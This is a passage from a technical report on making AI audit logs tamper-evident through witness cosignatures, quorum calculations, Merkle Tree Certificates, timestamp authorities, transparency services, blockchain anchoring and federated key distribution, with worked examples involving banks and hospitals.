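The time in the cosignature solves this problem. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that cosigns a checkpoint states that, at the given time, this was the largest consistent version of the log it had seen. A witness that has signed *g* will not sign *c* again, so the operator cannot get a new date on the old checkpoint from that witness. If a log really has no new records, its operator can resubmit the same checkpoint and receive a fresh cosignature. A monitor can therefore require cosignatures less than an hour old.

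A monitor also has to require enough fresh cosignatures. Suppose there are five honest witnesses and verifiers require cosignatures from two. The operator can send the new checkpoint to two witnesses and keep getting fresh cosignatures on the old one from the other three. A monitor that requires only three would accept the old checkpoint, so it needs to require four. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* acknowledges that monitors may need more cosignatures than verifiers do, but leaves open how monitors would get them.

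All of this depends on the witness keeping a record of what it signed. The protocol requires the witness to save the new checkpoint before it replies, so that a crash cannot erase a checkpoint the witness has already cosigned. The witness must also check the old size and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if requests to cosign checkpoints for seven and nine records arrive almost together, the witness could save the nine-record checkpoint and then overwrite it with the seven-record one. The bank could then submit different versions of records 8 and 9.

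Restoring a backup causes the same problem, and the saving rule doesn't prevent it. Suppose the witness backs up its data on Monday night, when the bank's log holds six records, and cosigns the checkpoint for eight on Tuesday. Its disk then fails, and its staff restore Monday's copy. The bank can now submit a checkpoint with different records 7 and 8, along with a valid proof that it extends the six records in the restored copy. The witness signs it and has now cosigned two conflicting checkpoints without any bad intent. An outsider who finds both cannot easily tell the mistake from collusion. A careful witness operator would retire the signing key after such a restoration and start using a new one.

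### How many cosignatures are enough

A verifier shouldn't depend on one witness, which may be corrupt, careless or offline. It therefore sets a quorum, which is the minimum number of cosignatures it requires from a named set of witnesses. The right number can be found with a short calculation.

Let *n* be the number of witnesses in the set and *k* the number of cosignatures that every verifier demands. To maintain a split view, the bank needs *k* cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2*k* in total. There are only *n* witnesses, so at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both. An honest witness never does this, because each checkpoint it signs extends the one before. If at most *f* witnesses are dishonest, the bank therefore cannot succeed as long as

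2*k* − *n* > *f*

A high quorum makes fraud harder but also makes the log easier to disrupt, since a dishonest witness can refuse to sign. For the log to keep running when *f* witnesses refuse, the others must be enough to fill the quorum:

*k* ≤ *n* − *f*

The largest quorum that meets this second condition is *n* − *f*. Substituting it into the first condition gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*. Since *n* is a whole number, the set needs at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses. Syta and colleagues give the same ratio for their much larger groups, where 1,000 of more than 3,000 witnesses could collude and still be unable to rewrite or split the log.

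If a log needs cosignatures from only three of five witnesses, one dishonest witness can let the bank show two histories. The bank shows its first version to witnesses 1 and 2 and its second to witnesses 4 and 5, all of them honest. Witness 3 signs both, so each version has three valid cosignatures.

If a log needs cosignatures from five of its seven witnesses, two dishonest witnesses cannot get two conflicting versions accepted. Even if they sign both, each version still needs three more cosignatures. That would take six honest witnesses, since each signs only one version, and there are only five. If the two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign anything, the other five can still keep the log running.

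| Quorum | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Missing witnesses it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends an odd number of witnesses, ideally. The threshold matters more, since three out of four withstands a dishonest witness and three out of five does not. A witness restored from an old backup counts as dishonest here, whatever its intentions. The calculation also assumes that witnesses fail separately. If one company controls three of the seven, a single bad decision there can defeat the five-of-seven rule.

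#### Verifiers with different witnesses

The calculation so far applies when every verifier uses the same set of witnesses. Suppose instead that the insurer relies on witnesses 1 to 4, the internal investigator relies on witnesses 5 to 8, and each requires three cosignatures. The bank sends one version of its log to the first group and a different version to the second. All eight witnesses are honest, and each cosigns the single consistent history it sees. Neither verifier is protected by the other's witnesses, so each accepts the version it receives.

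Witness sets that partly overlap give partial protection. If the insurer uses witnesses 1 to 5, the investigator uses witnesses 3 to 7, and each requires four cosignatures, the bank needs eight cosignatures from seven witnesses to show them different versions of the log. At least one of the three shared witnesses must therefore be dishonest and sign both versions. If the insurer and investigator used the same five witnesses, at least three would have to sign both. This gives the bank's auditors, insurers and regulators a practical reason to agree on one set, even if each would prefer to choose its own.

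### Which witnesses are running

The first large attempt at a shared network was OmniWitness, software from TrustFabric, the Google team that maintains the company's certificate logs. Several participants ran it. According to transparency.dev, it covered the checksum database for the Go programming language, Android software, Linux firmware, the signing service Sigstore, and Sigsum, among others. The participants had trouble keeping their witnesses up to date because each had to make the same update whenever a new log joined or the software changed.

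TrustFabric's next project, the ArmoredWitness, is a small device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can plug in. transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians have 15 of these devices in place. Each firmware release goes into a separate transparency log, so outsiders can check what the devices are running. In theory, a quorum of 10 of the 15 would withstand four dishonest witnesses. But transparency.dev acknowledges that a single "reputational unit", TrustFabric, stands behind the entire network. A flaw in its firmware could affect all 15 devices at once.

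Sigsum has run its own witnesses. In July 2024, Sigsum listed two test logs, two test witnesses and one production witness.

Newer witnesses deal with the updating problem through shared lists of logs at witness-network.org. A log operator applies to join a list, and the witnesses that follow the list pick up the change automatically. One staging list, meant for services that are close to production, allows for 4,000 logs and 10 requests a second, and another allows for 40,000 logs and 100 requests a second. On either list, if all logs shared the capacity equally, each could have a checkpoint cosigned about once every 400 seconds. Since one checkpoint can cover any number of new records, this would suit even a busy AI system. But the operator could still change the most recent records for up to seven minutes after making them.

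IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, TrustFabric and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describe the witnesses that these organisations run:

| Witness | Status | Terms | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPng Networks, Kladje | Testing | 10 requests a second, best effort | November 2026 |
| IPng Networks, Krabbel | Staging | 100 requests a second, best effort | November 2026 |
| IPng Networks, Paraaf | Under construction | No launch date | November 2026 |
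| TrustFabric, Little Garden | Development | May disappear or change keys without notice | April 2026 |
| TrustFabric, Ring any bells? | Staging | Best effort, with no plans to reset data | April 2026 |
| TrustFabric, production witness | In preparation | Guaranteed service open to discussion | April 2026 |
| Geomys, Navigli | Staging | Runs the latest development software | March 2026 |

The limits are cautious, since IPng Networks tested Krabbel with 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs. Reliability is a bigger concern than capacity. Geomys, a company that maintains open-source security software, monitors its witness but does not page anyone when it fails, and warns that it is fairly likely to run into bugs. An AI company that wanted a five-of-seven quorum from this list would have to rely on test services run by only three organisations.

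IPng Networks promises to support its two running witnesses until December 2029 and to change their keys every year. An audit record may still matter after 2029. Verifiers can check cosignatures after a witness closes, because they need only the old public key, but someone has to keep a trustworthy account of which key belonged to which witness and when.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers and certificate authorities are now building cosignatures into website certificates, mainly to save space. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge it. ML-DSA-44, a replacement designed to resist such computers, takes 2,420 bytes. A certificate usually carries three signatures, one from the authority and two from logs. Together they would grow from as little as 192 bytes to 7,260, and a browser would have to download them for each new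 connection.

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends ML-DSA-44 for new witnesses too. Five such cosignatures take up about 12 kilobytes. That would slow down a web page, but it hardly matters for an audit record that someone may open once in ten years.

#### One log for each authority

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certificate authority keep its own log of what it issues, instead of sending precertificates to several outside logs as authorities do now. Adding an entry to the log is part of issuing the certificate. The authority then signs the new state of the log and sends it to outside cosigners, who check that it only adds to the previous state. The finished certificate contains the website's details, an inclusion proof, and cosignatures from the authority and the outside cosigners.

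No promise is involved, so the omission attack no longer works. A certificate that never enters the log has no inclusion proof, so browsers will reject it.

Some of the cosigners are mirrors. *Transparency Log Mirrors* explains that a mirror first receives a checkpoint, then the new entries in packages of up to 256. It checks each package against the checkpoint, stores the entries and makes them public, and only then signs. Like a witness, a mirror can confirm that a log has kept to one history, but it can also supply the entries. This solves a problem with gossip, which let a monitor catch an operator rewriting a log but not recover the hidden certificate.

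Monitors also have less to download when they read mirrors of the same log. Under certificate transparency, they read every log in full because any two logs may hold different certificates. Benjamin (2025) points out in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* that mirrors of the same log can prove that they agree. A monitor that has read entries 1,000 to 2,000 on one mirror can skip them on the next after checking that the two mirrors' checkpoints are consistent.

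To save more space, the authority periodically marks a checkpoint as a landmark, about once an hour in Benjamin's description. Browser makers send the landmarks' hashes to browsers in the background. A website can then give an up-to-date browser a certificate with no signatures and an inclusion proof leading to a landmark. Other browsers receive the longer version.

Ben Laurie, one of the inventors of certificate transparency, objected that the design still requires authorities to keep a log running without interruption, one of the hardest parts of the old system. If the log stops, the authority cannot issue certificates. Laurie would rather let authorities run several unreliable logs and use whichever are working. Benjamin replied that mirrors can serve readers, so the authority only has to put its own certificates in a single order. An authority that needs more capacity could also run several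 logs. A breakdown would still delay new certificates, but it could no longer leave a valid certificate invisible to monitors, as a missed deadline can today.

#### A quorum of one mirror

Slides from transparency.dev (2025) list several rules that Chrome could adopt. It could require two outside mirrors, or one if the authority's own public log counted as the other copy. It could also rely on its own cosignature, which would make certificates smallest but leave no outside mirrors. *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced a preference for the authority's cosignature plus one mirror run by a different organisation. Authorities would at first have to run mirrors for one another, because few organisations have a reason to volunteer.

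By the calculation above, one mirror is far too few to prevent a split view. A dishonest authority could send one version of its log to one mirror and a different version to another, and browsers would accept certificates from both. Benjamin answers that both versions would be public. Each mirror would keep the version it received and show it to every monitor, so anyone who compared the two would easily see the fraud.

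This works for certificates because anyone may read them. A bank or hospital that keeps its AI records private cannot count on the public to compare two mirrors, so its verifiers need a quorum large enough to prevent the split. But the new design resembles AI audit logs more closely than certificate transparency does in one way, because the organisation that creates the records also keeps the log.

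#### Where the rollout stands

The design is still a draft. The July 2026 version, with authors from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. But the largest browser makers have already committed to it. In early 2026 Google said that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures and would develop Merkle Tree Certificates instead. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reported in September that Apple had made the same choice for websites, with rules that call for three cosignatures and seven-day validity. DeBlasio's plan for Chrome allows certificates to last up to 47 days but strongly encourages seven.

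Chrome planned to start testing in July 2026. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) said applications for test cosigners would open that month. Ordinary copies of Chrome will trust these test authorities only if the user changes a setting. DeBlasio expected the next phase in early 2027. *A Hands-On Implementation of Merkle Tree Certificates for the Post-Quantum Web* (Trzupek, 2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as Google's target for a full list of trusted quantum-resistant authorities.

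Cloudflare intends to be among the first to issue the new certificates. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that the company aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March 2027. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it has applied to four programmes that decide which authorities browsers and operating systems trust. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully quantum-resistant from 2029 to 2027, partly because AI had sped up the research that threatens current cryptography. Let's Encrypt (2026) has a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source infrastructure, to develop its own version by the end of 2027.

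TrustFabric is writing software for the authorities' logs and for the mirrors. Chrome expects mirrors to follow the C2SP specification, which is not limited to certificates, so operators of other kinds of log may be able to use the same software.

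## Ways to anchor logs outside the organisation

A witness follows a log from one checkpoint to the next, while an anchor service can work from a single deposit. The main anchor services are timestamp authorities, transparency services and public blockchains. They differ mostly in what records they keep of earlier deposits and who can look them up.

### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority signs a record of when it received a hash. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies the usual protocol, RFC 3161. To anchor its log, the bank hashes a checkpoint and sends the hash to the authority, which may check the hash's length but must not examine it in any other way. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a unique serial number, but not the bank's name.

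The token proves that the checkpoint existed by the stated time. If the bank edits record 4 a month later, the log's new root hash will not match the stamped checkpoint, and an honest authority will not issue a token with last month's date.

But the authority does not compare requests. The bank can get tokens for two versions of its log within a minute, then give one version to the insurer and the other to the investigator. The authority also has no duty to publish its tokens, so the bank can discard an inconvenient one. A token is therefore most useful if the bank hands it over straight away, before anyone expects a dispute.

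Tokens can also help show which of two records came first. Each token may state a margin of error. If the hospital's token and the vendor's token both have a margin of one second, their times must be more than two seconds apart to establish the order.

A thief who steals the authority's key can sign tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. The authority's own records may help to tell genuine tokens from forged ones, or the bank can get a second token from another authority in advance. Even when an authority retires in an orderly way, every token signed with its key becomes invalid if it cancels its certificate without stating a reason. Keys also have a limited life, so someone has to timestamp old tokens again with a newer key. A bank that keeps records for decades may need to do this several times.

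### Transparency services

A transparency service records each deposit in its own Merkle-tree log, which auditors can read. The IETF, the standards body that published certificate transparency, set out a general design in June 2026 in RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Its examples concern software, such as a supplier's list of a program's components, but the design also works for other signed content, including AI audit records.

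The organisation making the deposit, called the issuer, first produces a signed statement. This consists of some content and a header that names the issuer and the subject. For the bank, the subject could be the mortgage chatbot's log and the content could be the latest checkpoint. Later statements use the same issuer and subject, so a reader can collect them all. Registration then takes five steps:

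1. The bank, or someone acting for it, identifies itself to the service.
2. The service verifies the bank's signature and checks that the required header fields are present.
3. The service applies its registration policy.
4. The service adds the statement to its log.
5. The service returns a receipt.

The registration policy is the service's rules for which statements it accepts. It can be as loose as accepting everything from known senders. The service must publish the policy in its log, apply the latest published version, and keep enough material for an auditor to repeat the checks on every statement it registered. An auditor can therefore detect when the service registers a statement that breaks its rules. A wrongful refusal is harder to detect because the refused statement never enters the log.

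The policy also determines how well the service protects against split views. The standard does not require the service to compare the bank's new checkpoint with the previous one, so under a loose policy the bank can register checkpoints from both versions of its log and get a valid receipt for each. Unlike a timestamp authority, the service keeps both checkpoints in a log, under the same issuer and subject, where an insurer with access can find them. A stricter policy could require a consistency proof with every new checkpoint, and the service would then refuse the second version, as a witness does.

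#### What a receipt proves

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), a companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt. A receipt contains the size of the service's log, the statement's position in it, the hashes of an inclusion proof, and the service's signature on the root hash. In one example, the proof for the 18th statement in a log of 20 needs three hashes.

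The verifier computes the root from the statement and the proof, then checks the service's signature on that root. The receipt normally leaves out the root so that the verifier's software has to compute it. This prevents a programming error in which the software accepts a valid signature on a root that does not match the proof. The verifier can do all this offline if it already has the service's public key.

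A service must add the statement to its log before it issues the receipt, whereas older certificate logs first issued a promise to add it. This prevents the omission attack but not the partition attack, because a dishonest service can still add the bank's statement only to a tree that auditors never see. The IETF requires services to keep a single history but doesn't specify how, though the options it mentions include trusted hardware and consensus protocols. Independent witnesses could also cosign the service's checkpoints.

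The receipt doesn't show when the issuer signed the statement. The bank can sign a statement on Monday and register it on Friday, or register statements in a different order than it signed them. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), a draft standard for communicating with these services, recommends adding a timestamp authority's token to the statement's header when an independent time matters.

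Receipts can also reveal more than the issuer intends, because they include the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of security breaches, where each receipt reveals how many notices came before it. A hospital group that registered only its AI incidents in its own log would have the same problem. Registering routine checkpoints in the same log would hide the number of incidents.

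#### Outages, old keys and stolen keys

Some logs take many seconds or longer to finalise an entry. The service can then give the bank a web address for collecting the receipt later. Registration may still fail in the meantime, so Birkholz and colleagues tell issuers that need to detect lost registrations to check that their receipts are available. An outage at the service does not affect a receipt the bank already has.

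A receipt may still be needed after the key that signed it has been retired. The draft recommends that services keep publishing retired public keys for as long as anyone may need them, and requires verifiers to store the keys for the receipts they hold. A service that is still running can also issue a new receipt for the same entry under its current key. If the service has closed and nobody stored the old key, nobody can verify the receipt.

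If someone steals the service's signing key, the IETF allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. The rollback also removes legitimate statements registered since then, so issuers need to keep copies and register them again. It also conflicts with witnessing, because a witness that has signed a later checkpoint will reject the shortened log, just as it would if the service were hiding something. The service would probably have to enrol with its witnesses as a new log and explain publicly what had happened.

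#### Sending only a hash

An issuer with large or sensitive records can sign a record's hash instead of the record itself, so the service can check the signature without seeing the record. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope*, published in July 2026 as RFC 9995, adds header fields that specify the hash function and, optionally, the type of the original document and where to find it.

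This differs from a detached payload, in which the issuer signs the record itself but sends it separately from the statement. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the service still needs the detached record to check the signature. A hospital that detached its patients' notes to keep them private would therefore still have to show them to the service.

If the hospital registers only a hash, it must also keep the original, because without the original the receipt proves only that the hospital once signed that hash.

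#### One statement, several services

An issuer can register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts to it. The receipts go in a part of the statement that the issuer's signature does not cover, so adding one does not invalidate the signature. If two of three services close, a verifier can still use the receipt from the remaining one.

Extra receipts do not automatically protect against a dishonest service, because the IETF lets a verifier accept a single receipt and ignore the others. If the insurer accepts a receipt from any of three trusted services, the bank needs help from only one of them to pass off a hidden or backdated statement. Adding a fourth trusted service would give the bank one more to approach.

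The insurer can demand more receipts. To illustrate the effect, suppose each service has a 2% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others:

| Receipts demanded | Dishonest services the bank needs | Chance that there are enough | Outages that registration survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 5.9% | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.0008% | 0 |

With one receipt, the insurer is worse off than if it trusted a single service, where the chance would be 2%. With two, it is far better off and can still tolerate an outage. The real chances are unknown, and services that share an owner or a hosting company may fail together.

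Requiring a quorum of witnesses gives a stronger guarantee than requiring receipts from several transparency services, because an honest witness refuses a conflicting checkpoint, while even an honest service will register it if its policy is loose. More receipts make a statement harder to hide, but someone still has to read the services' logs to notice that two statements conflict.

The IETF also lets a verifier skip checking the issuer's signature and rely on the service's check instead. A dishonest service could then attribute a forged statement to the bank. Checking the bank's signature as well prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

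### Public blockchains

In 1990 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to stop a timestamping service from backdating its own stamps. Each timestamp would include a hash of the one before it, so the service could not insert a backdated one without changing every later one. Later versions collected the requests from a short period in a hash tree, linked each tree to the previous one, and published the latest hash in a printed newspaper, so a forger would have had to replace every copy of the newspaper. The company Surety opened the first commercial service of this kind in January 1995.

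A public blockchain can take the newspaper's place. It is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single operator can remove an old entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses one to anchor records of AI agents. The recorder divides an agent's events into batches, for example of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links the batches:

value for batch *t* = SHA-256(root hash of batch *t*, value for batch *t* − 1)

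The recorder sends the 32-byte Merkle root of each batch of events to a small program on a blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous root. The program stores both with the sender's address, the batch number and the time. The events stay off the blockchain. To check an event, a verifier recomputes the root from the event's record and its Merkle proof and compares it with the one on the blockchain.

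Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed the recorder, made 100 deposits on a test network. The average deposit used 91,800 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum, a large public blockchain, charges for computation. At the prices the researchers assumed, a deposit would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum's main network and about $0.0023 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum. They measured only the gas use, and real prices fluctuate.

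They also created conflicting versions of a 10,000-event log, splitting it at ten different points. Their verifier detected all ten conflicts with anchoring and none without it. This follows from the design, since different events produce a value that doesn't match the one on the blockchain.

The test assumed that the verifier knew which program and sender address to check. A dishonest bank could run two recorders, anchor each through a different program, and direct the insurer to one and the investigator to the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that verifiers must learn the right program and address from elsewhere, such as a signed notice from the operator. They still describe the blockchain as the only option they compared that does not require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. That is true of the ledger, but the parties must still agree on a trusted source for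 the address, so the advantage is smaller than this description implies.

If the blockchain is unavailable, agents keep working and their unanchored records accumulate. Many layer-2 networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, although users can usually bypass it by going through the main network. Anchoring also reveals activity to anyone who knows the bank's blockchain address. If every batch holds 100 events, they can estimate how much its agents do each day.

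Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the recorder against a timestamp authority or a transparency log. They suggest either may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for organisations that have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense for organisations that cannot agree on any service.

### Arrangements for a group of organisations

If the bank, its chatbot vendor and several partners want to be able to check one another's AI records, they could share one log, keep separate logs with shared witnesses, or keep separate logs and enter one another's checkpoints in them. *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* describes a version of the third arrangement. At regular intervals, each member sends its signed checkpoint to all the others. Each recipient verifies that the checkpoint extends the last one it has from that member, archives it and returns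 a receipt.

| | One shared log | Separate logs, common witnesses | Separate logs, exchanged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a dishonest member can do | Withhold records or submit false ones. If it runs the log, it can also show a split view. | Withhold or falsify records, and rewrite those since its last cosigned checkpoint. A split view needs dishonest witnesses. | Withhold or falsify records, and rewrite those since the last exchange. A split view works if verifiers rely on different members. |
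| What an outage breaks | Nobody can register new records. | A log's outage affects one member. If too many witnesses fail, nobody can get new checkpoints accepted. | The offline member misses exchanges. Others are affected only if they need its receipt. |
| What members learn about each other | The records, or with hashes alone, who registers and how often. | Nothing, but the witnesses learn each log's size and growth. | Each log's size and growth. |

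A shared log is the simplest to search and puts every member's entries in one order, but if one member runs it, the group still needs outside witnesses. Shared witnesses suit competitors better because each member keeps its records and activity private.

Exchanging checkpoints can establish the order of events in different organisations without relying on their clocks. Suppose the bank's checkpoint covers its records 1 to 8, and the vendor enters that checkpoint as record 21 of its own log. The vendor must then have logged record 22 after the bank logged record 8. This could settle whether the bank approved a model before or after the vendor reported a fault.

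The exchange becomes cumbersome in large groups. Each of *n* members sends *n* − 1 checkpoints, so a round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, not counting receipts. Five members would send 20 messages, and 50 would send 2,450. If the 50 members sent their checkpoints to seven shared witnesses instead of to each other, they would send 350.

If the bank has only two partners and verifiers accept a receipt from either one, the bank can show each partner a different version of its log. If verifiers demand both receipts, either partner can block the bank by withholding its own. Members of a small group may also share an interest in hiding something. For example, a hospital and its vendor might both want to conceal an incident and could rewrite their two logs together. Periodically anchoring a checkpoint with an outside service would expose the rewrite.

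### How often to anchor

An anchor protects only the records that existed when the organisation made it. Suppose a bank anchors its log every hour, and at 10:05 an agent sends a payment without the required approval. Until 11:00, the bank can add a false approval and rebuild the log from that point. The 11:00 anchor will then protect the false version. Each record stays unprotected for up to an hour, and for half an hour on average.

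The table shows what happens if the bank anchors every minute instead, for an agent that produces one record a second. The costs use the blockchain prices assumed by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| | Every hour | Every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Most records exposed | 3,600 | 60 |
| Deposits a year | 8,760 | 525,600 |
| Yearly cost, Ethereum main network | About $60,300 | About $3.6 million |
| Yearly cost, layer-2 network | About $20 | About $1,200 |

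Anchoring a single log on the main network every minute is hard to justify. But a service could put the checkpoints of 1,000 organisations into one Merkle tree and make one deposit a minute for all of them, at about $3,600 a year per organisation. With witnesses, the limit is capacity, because the shared lists described earlier have room for about one checkpoint per log every 400 seconds.

An operator that anchors its log only after a set number of records can leave a quiet system's records unanchored for a long time. An agent that produces one record every ten minutes needs almost 17 hours to fill a batch of 100, so the operator should also set a time limit. Verifiers need to know that limit to detect late anchors, because an operator can delay an anchor while it changes the records. They could treat any period with a late or missing anchor as unprotected.

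Even a minute's delay before a record is anchored gives software time to alter it. For high-stakes actions, the organisation can require the agent to get a receipt from the external log before proceeding. For example, a bank's agent records the payment it intends to make, waits for the receipt and only then sends the money. The bank cannot change the recorded request after seeing how the payment turned out. Waiting for the receipt may take many seconds if the log is slow, which is usually acceptable for a large transfer but not for every reply in a customer chat.

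## How organisations agree on whose keys to accept

Receipts, timestamps and cosignatures are useful only to a verifier that has the right public keys. Suppose the bank sends its insurer the record of a payment by one of its AI agents, with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint that carries five cosignatures. Every signature is valid, but the bank could have invented the witnesses and generated their keys itself. The insurer needs evidence from a source other than the bank that each key belongs to the organisation named beside it.

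### Ways of distributing keys

The simplest method is a list fixed in software, like the list of log operators' keys that Google supplies with Chrome. This works for browsers because a few companies supply nearly all of them and update them automatically. Auditors of AI records have no such supplier. Organisations can instead exchange keys in pairs, but eight organisations need 28 exchanges and 100 need 4,950.

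With a common root, one body signs a certificate for each member's key. Verifiers store only the root's public key and can accept new members without an update. But the holder of the root key can also certify a false key in any member's name.

Cross-certification joins groups that already have their own roots. If the banks' root signs a certificate for the hospitals' root key, a verifier that accepts only the banks' root can follow the signatures to the hospitals' root and on to an individual hospital. Ten roots that all certify one another need 90 certificates, or 20 if each exchanges certificates with a central "bridge" authority. Trust can spread further than anyone intended. If the hospitals' root has certified a root for makers of medical devices, the banks' verifiers may start accepting device makers the banks don't know. The banks can prevent this by writing limits into the certificate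 they sign for the hospitals' root.

A federation is a group of organisations that keep their own keys and logs but accept one another's under agreed rules. A chain of signed statements links each member to a trust anchor, sometimes through intermediate bodies. This arrangement resembles a common root, but the statements usually expire within days and contain rules as well as keys.

### A trust chain from the bank to the anchor

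*OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) specifies how such a federation can work. It is best known for website logins, but any protocol can use it. It has no category for operators of AI audit logs, so a federation would have to define one, which the specification allows.

Suppose a banking association enrols banks, and a trust anchor for the whole financial sector enrols associations. The insurer wants to know which key the bank uses to sign the log of its AI agents. The trust chain consists of four signed statements:

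1. The bank's statement about itself contains two public keys. Its federation key is for signing statements like this one, and its log key is for signing checkpoints. The statement also names the association as the body above the bank.
2. The association's statement about the bank confirms the bank's federation key.
3. The anchor's statement about the association confirms the association's key and sets limits on what it may do.
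4. The anchor's statement about itself contains the anchor's own keys.

The insurer must already have the anchor's public key from another secure source, and the specification leaves the choice of source to the federation. The insurer checks that no statement has expired and that the issuer of each is the subject of the next. It also checks each signature with a key from the next statement, so the key in statement 2 verifies statement 1. The anchor key verifies the last two. If every check succeeds, the insurer can accept the log key in statement 1 and use it to check the bank's checkpoints.

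#### Limits on members

In statement 3, the anchor can limit the association and everyone below it in several ways:

- **Length of the chain.** If the anchor allows one intermediate body, the association can enrol banks, but the banks cannot enrol anyone else.
- **Names.** If the anchor permits only names ending in ".banks.example", the association cannot vouch for a hospital. The anchor can also exclude particular names, and an exclusion overrides a permission.
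- **Roles.** If the anchor permits only log operators, the insurer's software must ignore any other role that the bank claims, such as witness.
- **Technical settings.** The anchor can require certain signature algorithms, for example. The association can tighten such a rule but not relax it, and a conflict between their rules makes the chain invalid.

A federation can also define its own kinds of limit, but software must ignore any kind it does not recognise. If an anchor restricted a bank to records of mortgage models, for example, some verifiers might not enforce the restriction. Rules about technical settings are safer in this respect because the anchor can mark a new kind of rule as critical, and software that does not understand it must then reject the chain.

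A valid chain proves that the bank is a member, but not that it keeps an honest log. Hedberg and colleagues offer a partial solution called "trust marks", which are signed statements that a member meets some standard. The anchor can publish which bodies may issue them. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, where the state sets the rules and private garages do the tests. An auditor could issue a trust mark to a bank after inspecting its logging system, and withdraw it if the bank failed a later inspection.

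#### Status of the specification

The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the specification, approved version 1.0 in early 2026 by 85 votes to none, with 20 abstentions. Version 1.1 is now also final, after a vote that ended on 5 May. The specification's editor writes on the blog self-issued that version 1.1 only separates the general rules from those for OpenID's login protocol, so the two versions are interchangeable.

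According to Jones, 14 implementations of the design took part in a compatibility test in Stockholm in April 2025, and nine in another in Amsterdam in February 2026. Italy chose the design in 2022 for its national electronic identity system. Connect2id's *OpenID Federation and the trust chain explained* describes that system as connecting about a dozen identity providers with thousands of applications. These uses concern logins, where a chain has to be valid only when someone signs in, whereas audit records need chains that verifiers can still check years later.

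### The European Union's list of lists

The European Union links many national trust anchors without putting one authority in charge of all the keys. Each member state publishes a signed "trusted list" of the providers it supervises, such as timestamp authorities. The European Commission publishes a signed list of these lists. According to the documentation page *Trusted List (TL)*, this list contains links to the national lists and the certificates needed to verify them.

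Suppose a Portuguese court has to check a bank's timestamp from a Finnish authority. The court's software starts with the Commission's signing certificates, published in the EU's Official Journal, and uses them to verify the list of lists. That list contains the certificate for Finland's list, which the software uses to verify the Finnish list and find the timestamp authority's certificate. National lists also keep a history of each service's status, so the court can see whether the authority was in good standing on the date of the timestamp.

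The European Commission sometimes has to replace its own signing certificates. In an example from its *LOTL Pivot Mechanism Explanation*, certificates C2, C4 and C5 are valid and the Commission wants to replace C2 and C5 with C6 and C7. It announces the new set in an edition of the list signed with C4, which belongs to both sets. For the next 15 days it uses neither the removed certificates nor the new ones, which gives verifiers time to update. The Commission archives that edition as a "pivot". A verifier that has been offline can start with the certificates in the Official Journal, then use each pivot to check the next.

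In an emergency, the Commission can publish a new set in the Official Journal at any time. This matters after a theft, because a thief with a valid signing key could also sign a pivot.

The European Commission issued edition 394 of the EU's list of trusted lists on 10 September 2026, and the next is due by 10 March 2027, according to the Portuguese government page *Lista de Listas de Confiança (EU LOTL)*. Verifiers should check for new editions much more often than every six months, since changes can appear at any time. They also need to keep their software current, because the Commission has warned that systems without support for version 6 of the list format may be unable to validate the lists correctly.

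### Detecting a key that was quietly added

A transparency service has to decide whose signatures to accept before it registers statements and issues receipts. A dishonest service could add a false key for the bank, register a forged statement and then delete the key.

RFC 9943 (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), the IETF standard for these services, requires each service to keep a list of trust anchors and to record both that list and its registration policy in its own log. The service must apply the latest published version of the policy. It can change the list or the policy at any time, but auditors must still be able to repeat its past checks.

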